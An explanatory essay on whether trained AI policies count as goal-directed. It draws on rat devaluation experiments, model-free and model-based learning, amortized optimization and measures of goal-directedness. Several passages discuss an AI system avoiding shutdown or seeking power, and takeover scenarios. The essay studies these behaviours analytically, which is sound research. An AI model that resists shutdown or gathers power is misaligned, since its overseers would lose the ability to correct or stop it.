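# Can a habit be goal-directed? Trained policies as cached optimization, and what predicts power-seeking

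## What psychology and alignment theory mean by "goal-directed"

A driver whose office moved across town last week may still take the usual turn and stop outside the old building. Another driver may think of the new address and work out a different route. Psychologists call the usual turn a habit, meaning a response that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome loses its value. They call the replanned trip goal-directed, because it is controlled by the driver's knowledge of where each road leads and where they now want to be.

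Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use "goal-directed" differently from psychologists. They are concerned with systems that reliably bring about some outcome, perhaps one that nobody wanted. Many of them will call such a system goal-directed even if it responds to each situation as automatically as a driver who takes the usual turn out of habit. A good deal of current AI fits this usage but not the psychological one. Training shapes a neural network over many attempts until its responses produce useful results, and the finished network may then respond without working anything out.

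The choice of word matters mainly because alignment researchers use it to predict how a system will behave. They expect a goal-directed system to show robust pursuit, which means reaching the same outcome even when the starting point, obstacles or available means change. They also worry that it will seek power, that is, try to gain or keep means that serve many different outcomes. Examples are money and, for an AI system, avoiding shutdown.

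### Policies, rewards and two kinds of control

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. "At the petrol station, turn left" is part of one. In AI, the policy is usually a trained network that takes in, say, a camera image and outputs a steering command. The definition allows any method of choosing the action, so a network that answers in a single pass and a program that compares a thousand routes before every turn both implement policies.

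Reward is a number that scores what happened, for instance 1 for arriving and a small deduction for each minute on the road. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase its expected total reward. Training uses the reward, but the finished policy never receives it unless the designers include it as an input.

Model-free control means choosing from cached values or responses. At a junction, a model-free learner might have a score of 8 for left and 3 for right, adjust the scores after every trip, and go left because that score is higher. It keeps no record of why left is good. Model-based control means computing the choice from a model of what actions lead to. A model-based learner would represent that left leads to the bridge, that the bridge leads to the office, and how much the office is currently worth. If the office becomes worthless, the model-based learner recalculates at once,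 while the model-free learner's score for left stays at 8 until unrewarded trips lower it. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) likewise expect model-free learning to produce habits because it relies entirely on past experience of reward and so cannot use new information about what an outcome is worth.

Many neuroscientists treat "habitual" and "model-free" as interchangeable. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, think this is a mistake. They argue that habits may form through repetition alone, with no stored value behind them, and that the brain circuits for model-free and model-based learning overlap heavily with each other and with those for goal-directed action. They propose classing both kinds of learning as goal-directed, because both represent value, and treating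 habit as something simpler. Equating the terms also fits poorly with a result from Gillan and colleagues. Among 90 people tested online, stronger model-based learning went with greater sensitivity to a loss of value, but the strength of model-free learning was unrelated to that sensitivity. It seems safer to keep the words apart, using "habit" for behaviour that persists under a certain test and "model-free" for a way of learning or choosing.

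### Two senses of the word

In psychology, behaviour is goal-directed when it is controlled by both knowledge of what the action leads to and the current value of that outcome. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a laboratory test for each. In contingency degradation, the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal acts, and checks whether it then acts less. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless after training, then checks whether the animal performs the action less. This check is done without delivering the outcome, because an animal that experienced the worthless outcome after each response might learn a new response. These tests provide evidence of what controls the behaviour, but they can mislead. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that when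 devaluation is only partly successful, people who still want the outcome appear to be acting out of habit.

In alignment theory, a system is goal-directed when an observer can predict its behaviour well, including in new situations, by assuming that it acts to bring about some outcome. For example, someone who cannot foresee which streets a taxi will take can still foresee that it will end up at the airport. The definition has to include new situations because some goal can be made to fit any past behaviour, even a falling stone's. A goal that scores 1 for exactly what happened and 0 for everything else always fits, but it is useless for predicting what comes next.

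Alignment writers define goal-directedness in different ways. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry, *Goal-Directedness*, describes agents that may represent a desired end state, compare it with the present and plan a way from one to the other, which is close to what psychologists mean. The version on its sister site, LessWrong, also allows for "implicit goal-directedness", in which an agent with no internal representation of a goal may still learn a policy that makes its surroundings converge on a certain state. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure for either a known utility function (a scoring of outcomes) or a whole class of candidate functions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that any such number indicates only how well a formal model fits the system and is not an objective measure.

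### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the standard account of how a system without a goal inside it could behave as if it had one. It distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization means searching for the best action at the moment of decision, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves, scores the results and picks the best branch. Amortized optimization means learning a mapping from situations to good solutions in advance, so that no search is needed when the system has to act.

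The mathematics is short. For direct optimization, let $x$ be the situation, $y$ a candidate answer and $f(y; x)$ the cost of that answer in that situation. The optimizer solves

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

afresh for every $x$. For the driver, $x$ is the present position, the traffic and the destination, $y$ is a route, and $f$ is the number of minutes it takes.

The amortized version needs a collection of situations together with their solutions $y^*(x)$, and a function $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$, usually a neural network, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training solves

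$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \big[ L\big(y^*(x), \hat{y}_\theta(x)\big) \big]$$

where $p(x)$ describes how often each situation turns up in training and $L$ penalizes the distance between the network's answer and the solution. The minimum is now over $\theta$, the parameters of one function that has to serve for all situations, where before it was over answers to a single situation. (The notation follows Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Millidge writes the pair for a problem in Bayesian statistics, in which each answer is a set of parameters for a probability distribution.)

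Solved examples are often unavailable. Nobody has a list of the best motor commands for a walking robot. Amos describes a second way of training that does without them and adjusts the parameters to make the cost itself small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \big[ f\big(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x\big) \big]$$

Much of reinforcement learning fits this pattern, with the cost $f$ being the negative of an action's expected reward. Either way, training produces a cached policy, which runs without further search. Amos defines a "fully amortized" model as one that maps the situation to an answer without accessing $f$ at all. The objective therefore affects the model's answers only through the parameters it shaped during training.

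The word "amortized" comes from spreading a cost over many uses. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps of computation per decision, while a network takes 1,000,000 steps to train and then 1 step per decision. After $n$ decisions the search has used $1{,}000n$ steps and the network $1{,}000{,}000 + n$, so the network has used fewer in total from the 1,002nd decision on. After a million decisions the search has used a billion steps and the network two million. The reduction in computation per use can be larger than in this example. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to match the quality of solutions that take 8 seconds to compute from scratch.

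All this assumes that the objective stays the same. If the destination changes after every 500 decisions and the network must be retrained from scratch each time, the network takes 1,000,500 steps per period and the search takes 500,000. Caching saves computation when conditions are stable, and psychologists explain habits in a similar way. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe habits as a way to act quickly and with little mental effort, mainly in stable, low-risk contexts.

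A habit might also form in much the way that a network can learn by copying solutions a search has found. In the model that Miller and colleagues favour, the habit system strengthens whatever action the agent often takes in a given situation, including actions the goal-directed system chose, so behaviour gets "passed on" from one system to the other. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better. The habit system shifts to B only once the agent has been choosing it consistently, long after the swap.

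Many systems mix the two kinds of optimization. Millidge points to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in which trained networks suggest promising moves and a search then examines them. He also counts chain of thought, where a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a very basic form of direct optimization. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later summary of his essay, describes the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, which seems right given how common hybrids are.

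### The puzzle and three questions

Suppose engineers train a robot to reach a charging dock from anywhere in a building, using a network that turns each camera image straight into a wheel command. If they carry the robot to another room, it drives back to the dock. If they cut the dock's power, it still drives there, because none of the network's inputs show whether the dock has power. A psychologist would classify the trip as a habit. An alignment researcher would call it goal-directed, because they could predict the robot's movements from any room by assuming that it acts to reach the dock. Both are right, since a cached policy can fail psychology's test and still steer the world towards an outcome.

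We also can't tell from a system's steering what happens inside it. One commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* says that a trained policy can look as if it pursues a goal without running any search. Another suspects that networks good enough to imitate purposeful humans must be doing something close to search internally.

Three questions pull apart what the single word runs together, and one can put them to a rat, a chess network or a language model alike:

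1. Does the behaviour change, without retraining, when the outcome loses its value?
2. Does it still reach the outcome when conditions change?
3. Does it keep or acquire means that serve many outcomes?

The moved office changes both value and conditions, since the old building is no longer worth reaching and the route to work is different. On a public holiday, only the value changes: the road is the same, but there is no reason to go to the office. A driver who knows the date and sets out anyway shows no sensitivity to value. When floods close the bridge on a working day, a driver who gets to the office by another road is coping with changed conditions. Fuel, a valid licence and a working car are general means because they are useful for a trip to almost anywhere, including the office.

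Sensitivity to value depends on whether the outcome's current worth enters the computation when the agent acts. Search with an up-to-date objective guarantees that it does. A cached policy usually lacks it, but there is an exception, because designers can make the goal part of the situation $x$. A network that trained on thousands of destinations, and that receives today's destination as an input, will take a different road when the destination changes, and it need not search to do so. Such a system is retargetable, meaning that someone can aim it at a different outcome by changing a parameter. (Changing the reward function and training again also counts as retargeting, though it would not help a system pass the devaluation test, which rules out retraining.)

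Coping with changed conditions depends on other things. A cached policy copes to the extent that its training carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on (out of distribution). Millidge expects direct optimizers to go further beyond their past behaviour, but a planner also depends on the accuracy of its model. A planner with an old map will stay at home on the holiday, but on the working day it will direct the car to a bridge that no longer exists. A cached policy that met many closed bridges in training may find a way round this one, yet still set off on the holiday.

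Whether an agent pursues general means, such as fuel, also depends on its time horizon and surroundings. A planner that looks only five minutes ahead responds when an outcome loses its value, but it never stops for fuel. A driver who fills the tank every Sunday out of habit maintains a general means without thinking about its purpose, and may do so even the day before selling the car. Similarly, an AI system that avoids shutdown may have calculated that it cannot finish its task once it is off, or it may be repeating a response that training happened to reinforce. Making the task worthless and observing the system again would help distinguish these explanations, since a system that resisted only for the sake of the task would no longer have a reason to resist.

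## The rat that keeps pressing the lever

In experiments on rats, psychologists developed the method of making a task worthless and then observing the behaviour again. A hungry rat in a small chamber learns that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet, and soon it presses steadily. The pressing could be goal-directed, or it could be a habit, formed as the food strengthened a link between the chamber and the movement. As the lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* explains, both processes would produce the same behaviour as long as the rat likes the food.

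### Pellets, illness and an empty test

To separate the two, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed what the food was worth. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the steps:

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived free, whatever the rat did.
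2. The experimenters removed the lever. They let the rat eat one kind of pellet and then made it ill, until it refused that kind. Some rats lost their taste for the pellet they had earned, others for the free one.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it now delivered nothing.

The free pellet makes the comparison fair because every rat had been ill and had come to dislike a food. The groups differed only in whether the lever had delivered that food.

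Rats that had come to dislike the pellet they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free pellet. The lever had never given the first group a pellet they disliked at the time, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the laboratory rat "fits the teleological model", meaning that knowledge of the goal controls its pressing.

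A purely goal-directed rat should stop pressing altogether, but these rats only slowed down. In 2016, Dickinson recalled "some residual responding" that seemed unaffected by the devaluation and that he and his colleagues had suspected was habit. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* resolves this by applying "habitual" and "goal-directed" to processes, both of which can contribute to the same action. That seems sensible, though habit is not the only possible explanation for the remaining presses. When a lever stops working, a rat may also press it to find out what has changed.

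### When rats fail

Three earlier teams had found no effect of devaluation. Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to how the lever delivered food. The earlier experiments used an interval schedule, on which a new pellet becomes available after a certain average time. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of earning a pellet. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to earn food on either, but only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation.

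Perez and Dickinson think rats learn that pressing produces food from how closely the rate of food follows the rate of pressing. If each press has a 1 in 20 chance of delivering a pellet, a rat that speeds up from 30 presses a minute to 60 goes from 1.5 pellets a minute to 3. If instead a pellet becomes available every 20 seconds on average, the rat can't collect more than about 3 a minute, and at 30 presses a minute it already gets nearly all of them. Pressing faster earns it almost no extra food, so it has less chance to learn that food depends on pressing.

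The amount of training also matters. Gillan and colleagues credit Adams with showing that habits can come to dominate after extended practice. Moderately trained rats press a lever less once they have gone off the food it used to deliver. Extensively trained rats keep pressing, even though they would refuse the food if someone offered it. This behavior is psychology's standard example of a habit.

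Long training does not always have this effect. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. The rats pressed less on the lever whose food they no longer wanted, even when it was the only lever present during the test, while rats with matched training on a single lever did not cut back. Having a choice during training seems to keep lever pressing sensitive to the value of the outcome.

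### A stored value and a computed one

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) give the best-known computational explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They propose that the brain runs a model-based controller and a model-free one side by side. They draw the rat's task as a small tree. The rat can first press the lever or put its nose into the food tray. Pressing the lever drops a pellet, and if the rat then goes to the tray, it eats the pellet, which is worth 1. Any other order earns 0.

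The model-based controller stores the tree. To value a press, it looks ahead to the best thing that could follow:

$$Q(\text{press}) = \max\big(R(\text{go to tray and eat}),\; R(\text{press again})\big) = \max(1, 0) = 1$$

Once the rat no longer likes the pellet, $R(\text{go to tray and eat})$ is 0, and the same calculation gives $\max(0, 0) = 0$. The value of pressing therefore drops to 0 before the rat touches the lever again.

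The model-free controller stores only the result, $Q(\text{press}) = 1.0$, with no record that the 1.0 came from a pellet. Illness in the absence of the lever leaves that number at 1.0. It can change only when the rat acts again, through an update such as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that follows immediately, $s'$ the next situation and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Suppose the lever delivers pellets again and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On the first round the rat presses and a pellet drops, but the stored value of going to the tray is still 1.0, so the value of pressing stays at 1.0. Only when the rat reaches the pellet does the tray's value fall, to 0.5. On the second round the value of pressing falls to 0.75, and on the third to 0.5. The bad news travels back one step at a time.

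Even this cannot happen in the devaluation test, because no pellets arrive. The rats learn that the lever no longer delivers pellets, but so do rats whose food has not been devalued, so experimenters compare the two groups.

Daw and colleagues also explain why long training would shift control to the stored value. In their model, each controller tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the more certain one supplies the value. The model-based controller is more certain early on, when experience is scarce, because it looks ahead through the tree, so one new fact immediately changes every value that depends on it. But the model also assumes that each step of looking ahead adds some error that practice does not remove, while reading a stored value adds almost none.

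The lever is two steps from the food, so after enough training its stored value becomes more reliable than the model-based estimate. The tray is only one step away, so there the model-based estimate remains more reliable. Rats do seem to behave this way, going to the tray less for a devalued food even after extensive training, although Daw and colleagues describe that evidence as less persuasive. With two levers and two foods, the same amount of experience is spread over more situations, so the stored values stay less reliable and the rat remains sensitive to devaluation.

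Brain lesions also fit the idea of two controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. With damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing after devaluation. These results are good evidence that two separable processes exist, but weaker evidence that the habitual one stores values, because any process that ignored the outcome would produce the same pressing.

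### Habits without values, and habits as chunks

If habits form through repetition alone, as Miller and colleagues argue, the overtrained rat presses the lever just because it has done so many times in this chamber. The idea is old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) notes that Thorndike proposed a law of exercise, which says that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward, as well as his law of effect, which says that animals repeat rewarded actions.

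If someone performs an action often for little reward, the resulting habit should be weak if habits store values and strong if they come from repetition. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, found little direct evidence for the repetition account. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, later varied how often people made a response separately from how much reward it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit. That supports a role for repetition in people, but it does not show that the rat's habit works the same way.

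*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) offers a third account, in which the rat never stops planning. Early in training, it considers each action separately. With practice, actions that always go together fuse into a chunk, such as "press, go to the tray, eat". The rat then chooses among whole chunks without evaluating the steps inside them, so if the value of something inside a chunk changes, it still chooses the chunk as before.

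Chunking also explains a mistake that stored values do not predict. Once a chunk starts, it runs to the end. A monkey that has learned to press a series of buttons for a reward will finish the series even if the reward arrives halfway through. People who mean to take off only their shoes sometimes take off their socks as well. Dezfouli and colleagues tested 15 people who made two choices in a row on each trial. If people repeated the first choice from a rewarded trial, they tended to repeat the second as well, even when the first had led somewhere different this time.

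The strongest evidence for chunks over repetition alone comes from rats that learned two sequences of actions for two foods, which Balleine and Dezfouli describe in *Hierarchical Action Control*. The individual responses were insensitive to devaluation, but the rats performed the whole sequence less when they no longer wanted the food it earned. If repetition alone had built the sequence, its outcome should not have mattered. Whether the rat's behaviour is labelled habitual or goal-directed therefore depends on whether one looks at a single press or the whole sequence.

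### People who would not form habits

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people by giving them more practice. This should have been easy if repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits.

| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
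| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days |
| Press a key to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days |

In the first experiment, a signal on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the person could prevent by pressing the left pedal. Signals on the right worked the same way for the right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the person so. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the wrist still connected, and longer training did not significantly change the gap. The noise experiment came closer to a significant effect of training length, with a p-value of 0.062, but people with 96 trials per signal were no less sensitive than people with 4.

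These tasks differed from the rat's in two ways that might matter. People could choose between two responses, and in rats a choice of levers prevents habits. They also learned about the devaluation by being told. The snack experiments removed both differences. They copied a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, until then the only one to have produced habits in people by overtraining. Each signal came with a single active key, rewards followed an interval schedule, and people ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. In New York, the three-day group pressed 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times. Both groups still favoured the snack they had not just eaten, and to a similar degree.

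Other teams have since had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a mobile phone game in which longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) presents a task that produces inflexible responding within about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and 30% in another. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, reports that the other standard test, which changes whether the response produces the reward, did not reveal habits.

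The number of repetitions therefore poorly predicts whether a person's behaviour will pass the test. Group averages can also hide differences between participants. Watson and colleagues describe a study by Pool and colleagues in which about two thirds of participants responded roughly as often for the devalued food as for the other food. The remaining third were sensitive enough to the devaluation to make the group average look goal-directed.

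### What a failed test leaves open

An animal fails the devaluation test when the experimenter finds no difference, which is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Watson and colleagues point out that the animal may be confused or may never have learned what the lever produced, and that a small experiment may miss a real difference. The length of the test also matters, because the animal gradually stops pressing for either food when none comes, and the difference disappears.

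Another difficulty, which worries Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, is that devaluation may be only partial. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue linked to an outcome prompts people or animals to work for it. Mild devaluation, such as letting them eat their fill, left these prompted responses intact, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

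Even when the devaluation is complete and the failure is real, there are at least two possible causes, a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and Gillan and colleagues note that the test cannot distinguish them. This matters in psychiatry because people with compulsive disorders often fail the test. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour weak goal-directed control as the explanation for these patients, since practice did not affect performance on the tests they used.

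Failing the test also doesn't show that the animal has stopped planning. The chunking account describes one planner that fails it, and another can fail because of how it sorts its experience. Suppose a rat becomes ill in its home cage but treats the lever chamber as a separate situation with its own rules. In the chamber, it looks ahead, expects a good pellet and presses. Simulated agents that only plan behave this way, and the effect appears after overtraining, as in real rats. Such an agent still refuses the pellet when offered it, so the usual check that the devaluation worked would not reveal the problem.

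When an animal fails a well-run devaluation test, we can conclude only that the outcome's current value had little influence on the measured response. The animal may be relying on a stored value, simply repeating a past action, running through a chunked sequence of actions, or following a plan based on the wrong situation. Telling these apart takes further experiments, such as changing how often an action occurs without changing its reward, or devaluing the outcome of a whole sequence. Likewise, a trained system that carries on after its outcome becomes worthless may still be searching, but with an outdated objective.

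### The three questions for the rat

The rat's training determines whether it changes its behaviour when the food loses its value. After moderate practice on a ratio schedule, it presses less but does not stop. After long practice with one lever and one food, it keeps pressing as before, but if it trained with two levers and two foods, it presses less even after long practice.

Devaluation experiments provide little evidence about whether the rat would still reach the food under new conditions, because the chamber and the lever stay the same throughout. Experiments that change what the lever does are a better test. In one that Perez and Dickinson describe, each press had a 1 in 20 chance of earning food. The experimenters then began giving free food as well, with the same chance in every second without a press. Rats pressed less when the free food was the same as the earned food than when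 it was different, so they had noticed that the lever no longer made much difference. A habit in the strict sense should not adjust like this, and it would bring the rat food only while the chamber worked as it had in training. But Dezfouli and colleagues found that when the food stopped for long enough, habitual pressing came back under goal-directed control, presumably because the chunks had broken up into single actions.

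These experiments offer no evidence either way about keeping or acquiring means that serve many outcomes. The lever produced one kind of pellet, and the chamber contained nothing that would have helped the rat get anything else. The overtrained rat's persistence should not count as a small case of power-seeking, because the extra pressing only gives it access to a pellet it would leave in the tray.

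## A lookup table and a searching player that make the same moves

Two programs can make exactly the same moves in a game even though only one of them works out its moves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes two such TicTacToe (noughts and crosses) programs in his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One takes the board and the rules as input and searches for the best move with the minimax algorithm. The other looks up the current board in a large table and plays the move listed beside it.

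Minimax works backwards from the end of the game. A finished game counts 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of an unfinished position $s$ depends on the positions $s_m$ that each possible move $m$ would produce:

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_m V(s_m) & \text{on the program's turn} \\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{on the opponent's turn} \end{cases}$$

The program assumes that its opponent will always choose the move that is worst for the program. The table can store the search's answer for each board. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ boards to list. Shah calls the table "not that giant" in a comment.

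Nobody could tell the programs apart by watching ordinary games, so Shah's test reverses the rule: whoever gets three in a row loses. If a program plays crosses and has two in the top row with the third square free, both programs would fill that square and win under the usual rule. Under the reversed rule, minimax gives that move −1, so the searching player goes elsewhere if it can, while the table player fills the square and loses. In Shah's view, only the searching player looks as if it is trying to win.

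The test closely resembles outcome devaluation, since a completed row changes from something worth having to something worth avoiding, and neither program is retrained. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the table. The searching player takes the rules as input, including the new value of a completed row, while the table player receives only the board. A minimax program with the old rule fixed in its code would also fail, and a table would pass if it had a second column for the reversed game and an input showing which rule applies. Search still has an advantage, because one program can handle any rule while the table needs a new column for each.

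### Shimi's comparison and Shah's reply

In 2020, a section on habitual and goal-directed behaviour in a standard reinforcement learning textbook reminded Adam Shimi of Shah's two players. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, his short post, compares the searching player to model-based control and the table to model-free control. The textbook has a similar example, in which two rats learn a maze, one by each method.

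Shimi noted that the likeness to model-free learning disappears if a programmer wrote the table by hand, because then nothing was learned. Shah had given other examples of behaviour without a goal, such as a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Calling these habits seemed forced to Shimi, because a habit is at least adapted to the surroundings in which it formed.

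Shah replied that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, since they search for a course of action that earns high reward, but that powerful model-free systems usually are too. One of his examples was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself, with its tree search switched off. Without the search, a trained network picks each move from the position alone. He said such systems "still seem fairly goal-directed".

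This looks inconsistent with his verdict on the table, since the network would also play badly if someone reversed the rules of its game. Part of the difference comes from his definition, which depends on how well a goal predicts behaviour in new circumstances. A new position and a new rule are both new circumstances. The goal of winning predicts the network's moves fairly well in positions it has never met, and predicts them badly once winning means something else. The network is therefore a partial case, which suits Shah's view that goal-directedness is a smooth spectrum. (He added that several people disagree and think that intelligence requires something like search, but that he did not understand their views very well.)

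Shah's most extreme example is an untrained program that gets out of mazes by always following the wall on its right. This rule works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so the program can escape mazes that nobody had drawn when it was written, even though it has no map and never looks ahead. Shah considers it "somewhat goal-directed". Shimi also asked about a planner that keeps using its old model after the world has changed, and Shah agreed that this would make it less goal-directed. So on his view, a system that searches can be less goal-directed than one that doesn't.

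### The argument for counting cached policies

Shah's reply points to a more general argument, which one can set out in four steps:

1. Training selects behaviour for its effects.
2. The finished policy's actions therefore track what the outcome requires: had the situation called for a different action, the policy would have taken that one.
3. Alignment researchers need to know which outcomes will follow when people use a system.
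4. A policy whose actions track what an outcome requires lets them predict that outcome, so it is goal-directed in the sense that matters to them, whether or not it searches.

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, supports the premise about selection in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He describes how reinforcement learning passes credit back from a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives no reward but leads to a place where the system can get 10. After enough attempts, the system will choose the second action. It has this disposition because of what the action leads to.

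The step from selection to tracking is the weak step. Training rewards behavior only in the situations that come up, and two different rules may earn the same reward in all of them. If food is always on the left, turning left earns the same reward as going to the food. So the premise holds only as far as training varied the things that matter, such as the location of the food.

The premise about alignment reflects a choice about which question to ask, and other people may reasonably ask a different one. Someone interested in machine minds will want to know how a system selects its actions, while a person deciding whether a warehouse robot can safely share a corridor with people mostly needs to know where the robot will go.

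### Does the policy just execute adaptations?

Evolution also selects for effects, yet hardly anyone thinks a cactus pursues a goal. Its spines exist because they kept animals from eating its ancestors, and as *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out, it will grow them in a greenhouse too. A critic could say the same of a cached policy. It carries out responses that worked in the past, and the outcome they served is only part of its history. Butlin makes a related point about the heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly, but is not an agent.

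The cactus can adjust much less than most trained policies can. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes "internal coherence", where the parts of a system jointly push towards one end, from "behavioral flexibility", where the system gets round obstacles to reach that end. A cactus is coherent but not flexible. The essay contrasts the cactus with a rat that has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it. If the rat starts six steps away, it might take three steps and paw the air, or it might walk all the way to the lever. Anyone who expects it to reach the lever is treating it as an agent with a goal. A robot that finds its charging dock from a room it has never been in should be treated the same way, because no list of its past movements would predict the new route.

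A cached policy can steer towards an outcome even though, as the critic points out, it usually doesn't adjust when that outcome becomes worthless.

One can accept the reply without accepting the more alarming stories about AI. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that those stories require a stronger property, "consequentialist planning", where a system forms preferences about outcomes beyond its training episodes and plans to bring them about. A policy can be coherent and flexible without doing that.

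### Doesn't every policy maximize something?

A second worry is that the definition excludes nothing, since some made-to-measure utility function will fit even the twitching robot.

Shah accepts that such functions must not count. He wants "human well-being" to qualify as a goal and "this particular policy" not to, but he admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. MacDermott and colleagues draw it in practice by letting the utility function depend on states of the world, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese, but not on the mouse's own movements. Without such a restriction, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the highest possible goal-directedness score. They give this as a reason not to measure a language model's goal-directedness by the text it outputs. They also mention the option of penalizing complicated utility functions.

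Under these restrictions, a goal that depends only on where the cheese ends up can lead to a wrong prediction about the mouse, so the definition isn't empty. The choice of goal still isn't automatic, because a researcher has to decide which states of the world to consider.

### Does the table stop at its last entry?

The table has no entries for a four-by-four board, so the table player can't play on one. The searching player can start as soon as it has the rules. A critic might generalize from the table and conclude that any cached policy is goal-directed only to the extent that its training data was complete.

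A literal lookup table for tic-tac-toe pursues a win only on that game's nine squares. But few interesting cached policies are tables. A Go board has 361 points, which allows $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$, far more than any computer could store. A network that plays Go well must therefore choose good moves in positions that were absent from its training. Researchers have measured how far this ability extends beyond the training data in chess networks that play without search. Search is also limited, since a minimax program can only predict what its rules describe.

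### Putting a number on it

MacDermott and colleagues give a formula for how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or its right. The mouse can see the cheese, moves left or right, and gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 otherwise.

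To predict a mouse that pursues cheese, we need some idea of how good it is at this. The method therefore builds a family of model mice, one for each level of success, and makes each as random as its level of success allows. For a single decision, the model mice follow

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\big)}$$

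where $s$ is what the mouse sees, $d$ is the direction it takes, $U$ is utility and $\beta$ sets how consistently it goes for the cheese. With $\beta = 0$ it tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it goes to the cheese nearly every time. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a real policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{m}} \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{\text{m}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

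Here $\Pi_U$ is the family of model policies, $D$ runs over the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The formula measures how much better the best model mouse predicts the real one than a blind guess would. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A model mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time best predicts a mouse that does the same. Under this model, the mouse's moves have an average log-probability of $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing blindly gives $\log \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69 = \log 2$, the maximum for one choice between two options.

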